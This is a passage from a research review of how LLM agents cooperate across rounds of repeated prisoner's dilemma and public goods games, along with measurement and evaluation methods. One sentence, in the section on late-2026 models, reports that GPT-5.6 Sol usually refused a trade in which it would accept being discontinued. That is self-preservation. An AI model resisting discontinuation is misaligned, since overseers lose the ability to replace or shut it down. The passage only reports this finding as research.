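There is little direct evidence of regular, lasting cycles. The two models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call unstable had only one run each, and the game between the Gemma agents ended in mutual defection. The clearest cycles come from a study of small models, and retaliation doesn't explain most of those cycles.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play ten-round games against copies of themselves. The agents didn't know how long the games would last, and they chose between actions labeled A and B, where A is the cooperative one. The researchers described each game in six different contexts, such as business or international relations, and ran 100 pairs in each, both with and without messages. The table shows how often agents in the prisoner's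 dilemma changed their action from one round to the next:

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% |

Without messages, 80 percent of Qwen agents and 86 percent of Granite agents switched between cooperation and defection every round. Noise can't produce this much switching, because an agent that cooperates at random with a fixed probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. The chance that it switches nine times in a row is at most 1 in 512.

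#### Ruling out retaliation

Whether the two agents switch together or take turns helps show which rule they follow:

| Rule that both agents follow | Both start by cooperating | One starts by cooperating, the other by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the partner's last move | Both keep cooperating | They take turns defecting |
| Do the opposite of the partner's last move | They switch together | Neither ever switches |
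| Do the opposite of one's own last move | They switch together | They take turns defecting |

Lorè and colleagues checked this in two other games. One was Harmony, where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. Both Qwen agents still switched moves every round in 591 of 600 pairs. In 73 percent of these pairs, the two agents made the same move as each other in each round, and in the rest they made opposite moves. Among the Granite pairs in which both agents switched every round, 59 percent made the same moves. Only the last rule can produce both patterns, because mutual copying can't produce switching when the agents' moves match, and doing the opposite of the partner can't produce it when their moves differ.

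The study doesn't report how often both agents made the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but the average payoffs and cooperation rates imply that they did so in about 79 percent of rounds for Qwen and 59 percent for Granite. Agents that retaliate out of step make different choices in every round, so this kind of retaliation can account for at most 21 percent of rounds for Qwen and 41 percent for Granite.

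Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat the last answer in their record. One of their tests supports this for Qwen. Using records of games with messages, they estimated how likely the model was to switch actions when the latest message was missing. Adding the partner's real message lowered that probability by 12.9 percentage points, and adding unrelated sentences instead, such as one about the color of the sky, lowered it by 7.4. If irrelevant text reduces switching, the switching can't be purely strategic. Changing the labels of the two actions every round would show whether agents avoid repeating a letter or an action.

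The games also lasted only ten rounds, which is enough to distinguish regular switching from chance but not to tell whether the switching would continue in a longer game.

#### Cycles that a switching rate misses

A switching rate above one half shows that an agent isn't choosing at random with a fixed probability, but a lower rate doesn't rule out alternation. In the example with Opus 4.6's response rates, agents would switch moves from one round to the next only 34 percent of the time, because many pairs would still be cooperating or stuck in mutual defection. The alternation would be visible in individual runs, or in a comparison of each agent's move with its partner's previous one.

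Lorè and colleagues also measure how often an agent's move matches its move two rounds earlier but differs from its previous move. An agent that alternates every round scores 100 percent, one that switches irregularly scores lower, and one that never switches scores zero.

#### Deliberate turn-taking

Some games reward taking turns. In the "battle of the sexes", two players earn something only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People who play it repeatedly often alternate between the two options, according to *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 instead chose its own preferred option in every round.

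*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied repeated negotiations between agents. The higher earner changed from one round to the next 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if a coin flip decided who earned more in each round. The higher earner alternated over all four rounds in 2.2 percent of games, compared with 12.5 percent for coin flips.

Agents can divide the total payoff fairly without taking turns well, so this comparison with chance is still needed. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied simple learning programs, not language models, that competed repeatedly for a single prize. Fairness scores based on total rewards often exceeded 0.9 out of 1, but the programs took turns less well than players choosing at random.

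## Does a pattern belong to the model or to the setting?

In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o agents kept cooperating with each other but gradually cooperated less in groups that included o1. A researcher could therefore label GPT-4o a stable cooperator or a declining one, depending on which groups they observed. Such a label is reliable only to the extent that it still holds with a new version of the model, a reworded prompt or different partners.

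### New versions of a model

Cooperation changed a great deal between generations of the small models that Affonso tested. In OpenAI's Mini models, average cooperation fell from 50.3 percent (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3 (GPT-5 Mini). In the even smaller Nano models, it fell from 15.1 percent (GPT-4.1 Nano) to 1.5 (GPT-5 Nano). In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5 (Gemini 2.5) and then 56.8 (Gemini 3). All of these models played against the same pool of models and scripts, so different partners can't explain the shifts.

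The newer models also followed different trajectories. GPT-4o Mini's cooperation declined gradually, while GPT-5 Nano defected almost constantly. Gemini 2.0 Flash's cooperation rate stayed below 19 percent in every round, but Gemini 3 Flash kept cooperating until the last round, when it stopped.

Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell about eightfold and defection rose from 50 to 94 percent, a drastic change for anyone expecting the same behavior. Affonso warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but that figure is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

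There isn't good evidence that OpenAI's models in general are becoming less cooperative. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time in Affonso's data, though only against scripted partners. In the 20-round games run by de Melo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 cooperated more than GPT-4o had (54.4 versus 42.9 percent), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated about as often as Claude 3.5 (56.7 versus 56.8 percent). This comparison is also imperfect, because the newer models had to explain every decision and the older ones mostly didn't.

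In the same games, Gemini 3 cooperated 52.3 percent of the time, close to the rates of the other two new models. The three differed in the last round against generous partners, when Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated in that round if the prompt had given its partner a good reputation, but not if the reputation was bad.

#### Two versions that look the same in one condition

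Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated an earlier study by Willis and colleagues with newer models. The models don't choose moves round by round. Each one writes 75 complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a third of them meant to be aggressive, a third cooperative and a third neutral, and a program plays them against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. A simulation then follows a population of 12 players in which attitudes that earn more tend to spread, until only one is left. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the models wrote their strategies from the default prompt:

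| Model | Equal start | Equal start, 10% of moves flipped | Aggressive majority at start | Aggressive majority, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Zúñiga Bolívar calls the two Claude versions virtually indistinguishable, which is true of the first column. With an aggressive majority, the newer version resists takeover much better than the older one if every move goes through as intended, but much worse if some moves get flipped. These gaps are probably too large to be sampling error, even though the earlier study seems to have run only 100 simulations per condition. But each model wrote just one set of strategies per prompt, and another set might give different results.

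Zúñiga Bolívar also finds that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than its generation does. The prompt seems to matter at least as much. With an aggressive majority at the start and no flipped moves, the four new models' figures ranged from 12 to 36 percent under the default prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure rose from 12 percent to 32 percent when the prompt disguised the game as a real-world scenario, and to 59 percent when the model had to criticize and rewrite its strategies. Each of the other three models also varied by at least 24 points across the three prompts.

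The study reports which attitude wins, so it can't show how cooperation develops within a match. The result also depends on how strategies spread. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found worse outcomes with newer models, in larger populations that evolve by a different process.

There is much less evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, but its agents choose from menus of trades with a counterparty. In one trade, GPT-5.6 Sol could accept being discontinued so that its counterparty would receive 10,000 extra credits. It usually refused, but mostly accepted under two of the counterparty descriptions. These choices show whether a model is willing to give something up, but not whether that willingness would last over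 repeated rounds.

### The same model with a reworded prompt

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of wording. Pairs of agents running on the same model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the prompt gave each agent a persona with a strategic character. Ye and colleagues wrote the same persona in plain, descriptive and tabular formats, and tested 30 pairs per format. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the plain version and 23.0 percent with the descriptive one.

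They also varied how the prompt framed the game and presented the history, for instance as a table or narrative. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
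| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

It's hard to rewrite a persona without changing its connotations, so part of the difference in the first row may come from meaning rather than format. Classifying models would still be a problem, because the researchers intended the versions to be equivalent. A study that used only one of them would have described GPT-5.2 as either highly cooperative or mostly uncooperative, depending on the version.

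Few pairs also seem to have cooperated at a rate close to 23.0 percent. The payoffs imply that the two agents made the same choice in over 90 percent of rounds. The 75.2-point drop has a confidence interval of 62.0 to 88.3, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points between pairs. If every pair had cooperated for two rounds and then stopped, there would be almost no variation. Most pairs therefore probably defected nearly all the time, while a few cooperated in most rounds.

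### How a group can look human when its members don't

A pattern can also depend on whether researchers look at the group or its members. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, recreated a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in a network. On a regular grid, 625 agents each had about four neighbors and chose one move per round to play against all of them. The prompt showed each agent what its neighbors had done in the previous round and what they had earned.

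Nine open models produced very different trajectories in this setting. Versions of Llama 3.1 with part of their alignment training undone also behaved differently from the originals. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues picked Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its trajectory came closest to the human one, with an early decline followed by a fairly stable level. Because they picked the closest of nine models, the rough match is weaker evidence than if they had chosen Llama 4 in advance.

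They then compared individuals, by calculating how often each person or agent cooperated over the whole game. The table shows the average of these rates and their standard deviation, for neighbors who stayed the same and for neighbors who changed every round:

| Network | Neighbors | People: average / spread | Llama 4: average / spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | Same | 36.8% / 17.0 | 29.1% / 6.9 |
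| Regular grid | Changing | 29.2% / 20.9 | 23.8% / 4.7 |
| Irregular | Same | 40.5% / 15.8 | 31.4% / 14.8 |
| Irregular | Changing | 32.2% / 20.9 | 36.1% / 8.9 |

On the grid, people differed from each other far more than the agents did. If identical agents each cooperated at random 29.1 percent of the time for 50 rounds, chance would produce a spread of 6.4 points. The agents' actual spread was 6.9 points, so little of it can be attributed to distinct personalities. On the irregular network with fixed neighbors, a simulation in which every player cooperated at random with the same probability matched the human distribution better than Llama 4 did, though the simulation had the advantage of using the human average.

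#### Different rules, same total

The agents also responded differently from people to the previous round. On the fixed grid, after an agent cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from a person's by 39 percentage points, averaged across different numbers of cooperating neighbors. After defecting, the gap was 22 points, and as more neighbors cooperated, the agents' chance of cooperating moved in the opposite direction from people's.

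Such large errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose that 300 of 900 players cooperated in the last round. Here are three rules that all lead to 300 cooperators in the next one:

| Rule | Cooperate again (of 300) | Switch to cooperation (of 600) | Total cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeat one's own last move | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Cooperate at random a third of the time | 100 | 200 | 300 |
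| Never cooperate twice in a row | 0 | 300 | 300 |

A plot of the group's cooperation rate would be flat at one third under all three rules. Under the first rule, players have long spells of cooperation and defection, while under the third, nobody cooperates two rounds in a row. The group rates would differ after a disturbance. For example, if all 900 players cooperated in one round, 600 would cooperate in the next under the first rule, 300 under the second and none under the third.

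On the fixed grid, Llama 4's cooperation rate correlated with the human rate at 0.61, but its changes from one round to the next correlated with the human changes at only 0.28. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random raised the correlation for changes to 0.47, but the response rules still didn't match those of humans. A human-looking trajectory is therefore a poor basis for predicting what agents would do in a new situation.

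### Different partners

In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, the partner's behavior affected cooperation much more than the choice of model did. The three newer models cooperated 91.2 percent of the time with generous scripted partners and 17.7 percent with exploitative ones, a gap of 73.5 percentage points. The most and least cooperative of the three models differed by 4.4 points.

Partners can also distort comparisons between models. Affonso found that Claude's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent, and suggested that cooperation increases with capability. But the Haiku models also played against other language models, many of which mostly defect, while the larger Claude models played only against scripts. A model that retaliates would cooperate less against the Haiku models' opponents than against the scripts alone, even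 if it followed the same rule with both.

#### Why self-play can magnify a small difference

Switching GPT-5.2 from the plain to the descriptive persona changed its cooperation by 27.1 points on average against fixed scripts, compared with 75.2 points in self-play. Ye and colleagues also found a larger effect in self-play for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the effect was 8.8 points smaller in self-play.

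Self-play can amplify a small change in the response rates used earlier for alternation. Suppose that a new format lowers an agent's reciprocation rate from 99 to 90 percent, while its forgiveness rate stays at 5 percent and it always opens by cooperating. Its cooperation rate over ten rounds falls by 8 points against a script that always cooperates and doesn't change against one that always defects. In self-play, the average falls from 96 to 69 percent, because each extra defection makes the partner more likely to defect as well. A test against scripts could therefore miss most of the drop in cooperation that occurs when many copies of the model interact.

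#### Fixed and changing opponents

People usually cooperate less when their partners keep changing. In the human data used by *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, cooperation over 100 rounds averaged 56.1 percent with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing ones. Five small open models didn't show this drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma went from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi rose from 28 to 50 percent.

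Phi's rise may have little to do with changing partners. In that condition, its opponent was an agent without memory, and the prompt left out any history with a specific opponent. The payoffs show that Phi's partners also cooperated more. In this game, a player's total is three points for each time the partner cooperated, plus one for each of its own defections. Phi earned 177 points with the fixed partner and 248 in the other condition, so its partners must have cooperated 35 times in the first and 66 in the second. If Phi could see its earlier results, it may have been responding to this extra cooperation. If it couldn't, the wording of the prompt is a likelier cause.

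The figures also seem to come from a single run of 100 rounds per model and condition. They show that Qwen's cooperation doesn't need a lasting relationship, but they can't separate the effect of changing partners from the effect of facing a different opponent.

Changing neighbors, rather than keeping them fixed, lowered Llama 4's cooperation by 5 points on the grid but raised it by 5 on the irregular network. People's cooperation fell by about 8 points on both. Changing partners also lowered cooperation in *CoopEval*, where the models could see their new partners' records.

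#### Groups that mix models

Most simulated societies consist of copies of one model, so their results are a poor guide to settings where different companies' agents meet. A mixed group's behavior isn't simply the average of how each model behaves among its own copies. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, for example, a single Qwen agent caused most groups of otherwise reliable Gemini agents to miss their target. Zúñiga Bolívar lists populations that mix companies' models as an open question.

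### The same model in a different environment

Changing the resource that agents share can alter which model does best, even when the partners and prompt format stay the same. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues built a fishery game similar to GovSim. Each society of agents ran on one of seven models. Agents chose how much effort to put into harvesting, voted on a shared norm and could punish each other. They started with altruistic norms, selfish norms or a mixture. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

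When the stock grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1's societies often lasted close to 50 rounds, while GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4's typically lasted about 30. DeepSeek-R1's harvest settled by round 15 or 20 and later rose slightly, but the other two settled at a lower level and stayed there. The choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time.

It accounted for only 6 percent when the stock grew back slowly. The larger models lasted longer if they started with altruistic norms, but the smaller ones overharvested early and collapsed whatever their norms. With the fast-growing stock, smaller models often did better with selfish norms, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little and starved. Survival therefore isn't a direct measure of cooperation, and restraint can help agents survive in one environment but make them starve in another.

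The way users divide work among agents matters too. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave researchers' agents a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result when one agent served everyone, and 30 percent when each researcher had a separate agent, even though the agents could message each other. These scores cover whole episodes, so they don't show whether the two arrangements also differed in how cooperation changed over time.

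### What a label has to include

A label such as "declining" is defensible only when it describes a model in a particular game, with a particular prompt, horizon, history length and set of partners. The horizon matters because GPT-5 defected in the last round only when Pal and colleagues told it which round was last. History length matters because several of the models tested by Liu and colleagues cooperated when they could see two rounds of history but mostly defected when they could see 80.

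For example, the claim that "Gemini 3 Pro is a strategic exploiter" is too broad. Affonso's evidence supports the label only when the prompt is neutrally worded, the last round is known, the model is given the full history, and its partners are scripted. Anyone using the model with a different prompt or among other companies' agents would have to test it again.

The model still matters. Nine models given the same grid, payoffs and prompt produced nine different trajectories, and Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than o1-mini in every variation that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried. A label should also carry over to new partners better if the agent ignores what its partner does, as the small Qwen 2.5 model seems to. Such an agent will behave the same with a generous partner and an exploitative one, whereas a reciprocator's trajectory always depends on how its partner plays. But an agent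 that ignores its partner may still be sensitive to its prompt, and the Qwen result comes from only one wording per condition.

Even a fixed combination of model, prompt format and partner type may not produce a single trajectory. The 30 GPT-5.2 pairs with the descriptive persona shared all three, yet they seem to have split into a cooperative minority and a majority that mostly defected. In such a case, the accurate description is the share of runs that follow each trajectory.

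## How should an evaluation measure change over rounds rather than an average?

When some runs of a model stay cooperative and others collapse, an evaluation has to count how many runs do each. An average can't show this, since all five example groups in the second section give an average of 10 tokens a round.

### Three numbers for each run

Three simple calculations capture most of the difference:

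- The slope is the change per round along the straight line that best fits the run.
- The mean absolute change is the average size of the step from one round to the next, whether up or down.
- The final gap is the last round's contribution minus the average of all earlier rounds.

For the five example groups, in tokens:

| Pattern | Slope | Mean absolute change | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildup | +2 | 2 | +10 |
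| Gradual decline | −2 | 2 | −10 |
| Stable middling level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternation | −0.61 | 20 | −11.1 |
| Endgame drop | −0.55 | 1.1 | −10 |

The three columns together separate the five groups, but no single column does so reliably. Buildup and gradual decline have the same mean absolute change, and gradual decline and the endgame drop have the same final gap. The slopes all differ, but those of alternation and the endgame drop are so close that a little noise could reverse their order.

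An alternating group's slope and final gap also depend on its first move. If the group started at 0 instead of 20, its slope would be +0.61 and its final gap would be +11.1, so only the mean absolute change identifies alternation.

Real runs can be harder to tell apart. A group that gives 20 tokens for five rounds and then nothing also averages 10. Its slope is −3.0, its mean absolute change 2.2 and its final gap −11.1, all fairly close to those for gradual decline. The largest fall in a single round distinguishes the two, at 20 tokens for the collapsing group and 2 for the declining one. It also helps to compare the last round with just the three before it, which gives a gap of −4 for the gradual decline, −10 for the endgame drop and 0 for the group that collapsed halfway.

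None of these measures shows how much a group gives. A group that always contributes everything and one that never contributes anything both score zero on all of them, so an evaluation also needs to report the opening contribution.

Researchers should calculate the mean absolute change for each agent before averaging, because changes cancel out in an average curve when runs or agents alternate out of step. For the slope and the final gap, averaging the values from several runs gives the same result as calculating them from the average curve.

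### Sorting runs into types

The simplest way to sort trajectories is by eye, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did with each model's average curve. This lets a reader spot an unexpected shape, but others cannot repeat the judgment exactly.

Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2018), in *Identifying discrete behavioural types*, checked how well visual sorting had worked on a related problem. They reanalyzed answers from 551 people in six experiments, including Fischbacher and Gächter's. Each person stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. These answers describe a single game rather than a trajectory, but they also form a list of numbers that can be sorted by shape. Earlier researchers had looked at plots to pick out "hump-shaped" answers, which rise and then fall. Of the 39 people they put in this category, 25 gave answers that were closer on average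 to those in another category than to the other hump-shaped answers.

Fixed thresholds make the sorting repeatable. The same earlier method counted people as conditional cooperators if a statistical test showed that their contributions rose with those of the others. But someone who adds one token for every four from the others can pass as easily as someone who matches them fully. Thresholds also separate nearly identical cases, as Affonso's cutoffs for strategic exploiters did with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1.

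#### Clustering

Clustering derives the groups from the data, but the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between any two players, how to group players who are close together, and how many groups to form. Fallucchi and colleagues measured distance by adding up the differences between two people's answers. They started with each person in a separate group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger least increased the variation within groups.

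Of the people clustered into four groups, 39 percent matched the others' contributions almost fully, 19 percent matched about half, and 26 percent mostly kept their tokens. The remaining 17 percent had little in common. Fallucchi and colleagues then tested the groups on a separate decision that the clustering hadn't used. Strong matchers contributed more than weak matchers, but the older method's conditional cooperators and hump-shaped contributors didn't differ. Types of language model agents should also predict behavior that wasn't used to define them, such as how an agent plays with a new partner.

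Choosing the number of groups still requires judgment. Fallucchi and colleagues used four to match the older method, although a procedure in their *Online appendix for Identifying discrete behavioural types* (2018) indicated five.

Trajectories pose an extra problem, because two players can do the same thing at different times. Take three players in a ten-round game:

- Player A gives 20 tokens for three rounds and then nothing.
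- Player B gives 20 tokens for seven rounds and then nothing.
- Player C gives 10 tokens in every round.

A and B differ by 20 tokens in four rounds, so their squared differences add up to 1,600. A and C differ by 10 tokens in all ten rounds, so their squared differences add up to 1,000. A method that compares players round by round would therefore group A with C, although A and B both stopped contributing abruptly and C never changed.

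Dynamic time warping solves this by stretching or compressing parts of each series before comparing them. It can match A's third round with B's third through seventh rounds, after which both give nothing, so the distance between them is zero. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert used it in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to cluster people in public goods games. They compared players on both their own contributions and the average contribution of the rest of their group, so giving generously among free riders counted as different from giving generously among cooperators.

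Time warping put people who abruptly stopped contributing into one group, whichever round they stopped in, while round-by-round distances split them across several groups. If o1-mini's agents also stopped one after another, time warping would group them by this shared pattern, which isn't visible in the model's average curve.

But the method ignores timing even when timing matters. If the comparison uses only the players' own contributions, a player who gives 20 tokens every round until a known last round, when they give nothing, is also at distance zero from one who stops giving after round 1. These two patterns, an endgame drop and an early collapse, probably have different causes. An evaluation that clusters this way should also record the round in which contributions fall most.

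The six clusters also account for only 29.5 percent of the variation between people's trajectories, and 27 percent of people were closer on average to another cluster than to their own. Five clusters scored slightly better statistically, but Hausladen and colleagues chose six as a compromise between the scores and ease of interpretation.

#### Hidden states

A hidden-state model treats each player as in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. A player responds to the other players differently in each state and can switch states after every round. A program searches for the responses and switching probabilities that make the observed choices most likely, then estimates each player's state in each round.

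Hausladen and colleagues applied such a model with two states to each of their clusters, and interpreted the states as intentions to cooperate and to defect. Free riders and steady cooperators mostly stayed in one state. Based on the model, they also defined a type they call Switchers, who made up 21.4 percent of the 2,938 participants and changed state in 39 to 48 percent of rounds.

A strict alternator changes its move every round, so its current move predicts the opposite move next. The Switchers' states in consecutive rounds were almost uncorrelated, so they are not strict alternators, although one of the paper's figures calls them alternators. Hausladen and colleagues argue that the Switchers' behavior is a distinct way of deciding rather than noise. But a player whose chance of switching is one half in either state is as likely to cooperate after defecting as after cooperating, like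 someone flipping a coin. With switching rates this close to one half, it is hard to tell from the model whether the players' intentions are changing or their choices are random.

The share of Switchers fell from 41 percent in games of seven rounds to 34 percent in games of ten, 10 percent in games of 20 and none in games of 30. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people commit to a strategy when they have more time. However, the seven-round games had groups of 10 to 100 people and the 20-round games allowed punishment, so length wasn't the only difference.

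The right number of states is also uncertain. Adding a second state improved predictions of choices not used to fit the model. But a standard score that penalizes complexity got worse with every added state, so a single state scored best.

### Working out the rule behind a trajectory

Players with the same trajectory can follow different rules. If two agents cooperate in all ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each may be using tit for tat, permanent retaliation, or unconditional cooperation. These rules lead to different choices only after a defection, so no statistical method can identify which rule an agent is using from such a game.

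#### Estimating how many players use each strategy

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students each play between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. As students gained experience, cooperation fell to low levels when the payoffs and the chance of another round were too low to support it in equilibrium. Under more favorable conditions, cooperation rose on average but still fell in several sessions.

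To explain choices like these, the researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them, apart from occasional mistakes. A program then estimates how many players use each strategy by finding the shares that make the observed choices most likely. Dvorak's *stratEst a software package for strategy frequency estimation* provides tools for this and credits Dal Bó and Fréchette with an influential use of the approach.

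If the assumed mistake rate is 5 percent, each choice that fits a strategy has a probability of 0.95 under that strategy, and each choice that doesn't fit has a probability of 0.05. Each additional mismatch therefore makes the observed choices 19 times less likely under that strategy. If an agent's choices over ten rounds differ from tit for tat once and from "always cooperate" three times, they are 361 times more likely under tit for tat.

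The method can only find strategies that are on the list. It also usually assumes that all players make mistakes equally often. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2025) points out this assumption and extends the method to relax it. The assumption is particularly doubtful when a study pools different language models, since some follow simple rules much more closely than others.

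#### Training a program to recognize strategies

A classifier learns to recognize strategies from artificial games in which the researcher knows each player's strategy. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh and colleagues trained several classifiers on four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its move if its partner cooperated and changes it if its partner defected. The best classifier identified about 94 percent of strategies correctly when 5 percent of moves were random errors.

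They then applied the classifier to games between language models and kept only labels it gave a probability above 90 percent. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 percent) and GPT-4o (34.1 percent), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was "always cooperate" (31.7 percent).

These shares are less informative than they look, because the classifier has to divide its confidence among four strategies even if an agent uses none of them. A strategy labeled with 95 percent confidence fits much better than the other three but may still fit poorly.

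In a larger study, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, the same research group (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves. Their new classifier was 98.5 percent accurate on artificial games with no more than 5 percent errors, but its accuracy fell to 93.6 percent with 10 percent errors and 81.1 percent with 20 percent.

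Han and colleagues first checked whether each agent's ten moves matched any of the four strategies exactly, and relied on the classifier alone only when none did. There was no exact match in 94.6 percent of the games labeled tit for tat and 97.1 percent of those labeled win-stay, lose-shift. They therefore treat the labels as resemblances and say that ten rounds can't establish which strategy a model is using.

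They also counted how many moves separated each agent from the nearest strategy. At the highest payoffs, Grok 4.20 was 0.4 moves away on average and GPT-5.4 Nano was 2.2. Two agents choosing at random would be only a little over three moves away, because one of the four strategies usually fits fairly well by chance. A distance of 2.2 is therefore only modest evidence that an agent follows any of these strategies.

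#### Measuring responses without naming a strategy

An evaluation can avoid strategy labels by measuring how often an agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Averaging these rates over the agent's own last move gives the effect of its partner's last move, and averaging them over the partner's last move gives the effect of its own.

The reciprocation and forgiveness rates alone can mix up these two effects. Suppose an agent ignores its partner and repeats its own last move 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that both players cooperated in 40 percent of rounds, both defected in 40 percent, and each was the only cooperator in 10 percent. The agent would look like a reciprocator, because it would cooperate 74 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 26 percent after its partner defected.

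In Han and colleagues' data, an agent's own last move affected its next choice more than its partner's did in all five models, though only slightly more for Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3-235B cooperated less after its partner cooperated. Some apparent reciprocity in self-play may therefore come from agents repeating their own moves.

#### Asking for the complete rule

Researchers can also describe each possible situation to a model and ask for its move. Pal and colleagues did this 50 times for the first round and for each of the four outcomes of a previous round. Their basic prompt described the game only as lasting "several rounds". All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but their other answers differed widely. The last column applies these answers to two copies of the model after one of them defects by mistake:

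| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | After exploiting its partner | After mutual defection | What should follow one mistaken defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Endless alternation |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Permanent mutual defection |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | Mutual cooperation after about 10 rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | Mutual cooperation after about 4 rounds |
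| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | 100% | Mutual cooperation after about 3 rounds |

These models' trajectories were still identical in the ten-round games without a known end, because no model ever defected. If a model had defected by mistake, one pair might have returned to cooperation while another defected permanently.

This approach covers situations that never come up during play, but an agent may respond differently when it can see a longer history. When Pal and colleagues described two previous rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. This pattern did not appear in its answers when they described only one previous round.

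The answers also depend on how the prompt describes the game's length. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes forgave defections under the basic prompt, but chose permanent retaliation once the prompt stated a chance of ending after each round, even a 1 percent chance. With that change in wording, the predicted outcome would change from recovery within four rounds to permanent breakdown.

### A design for an evaluation

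A practical evaluation could use 30 rounds and 30 runs per condition, with three descriptions of the horizon. Under each description, the model would play separately against copies of itself and each of four scripted partners. That makes 15 conditions and 450 runs per game.

Such an evaluation need not be expensive. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on all their games, including pilot and failed runs. Their most expensive model, Grok 4.20, cost $67 for 2,000 games. At that rate, 450 games with three times as many rounds would cost about $140, even if each game became nine times as expensive. Models that reason at length before each move would cost more.

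#### Count runs, not choices

Choices within a run are not independent, because players respond to each other and each round affects the next. An evaluation with 30 runs, each with two players and ten rounds, contains 600 choices. If half of the runs are fully cooperative and the other half fully uncooperative, the standard error of the cooperation rate is 9 percentage points. Treating the 600 choices as independent would wrongly give 2 points. Han and colleagues avoided this error by treating each game as one unit in their confidence intervals.

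The number of runs also determines which patterns an evaluation can detect. If cooperation collapses in 10 percent of runs, five runs have a 41 percent chance of including at least one collapse, while 30 runs have a 96 percent chance.

A report should show the individual runs. Hausladen and colleagues use a grid with one row per player and one column per round. Color shows the contribution, and the most generous players are at the top. Sudden drops, steady levels and alternation remain visible even with hundreds of players.

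#### Play more than ten rounds

Longer games make trends easier to distinguish from noise. If four agents each gave 0 or 20 tokens at random, the slope over ten rounds would have a standard error of 0.55 tokens per round, as large as the slope that the endgame drop produced in the first table. Over 30 rounds, the standard error would be 0.11.

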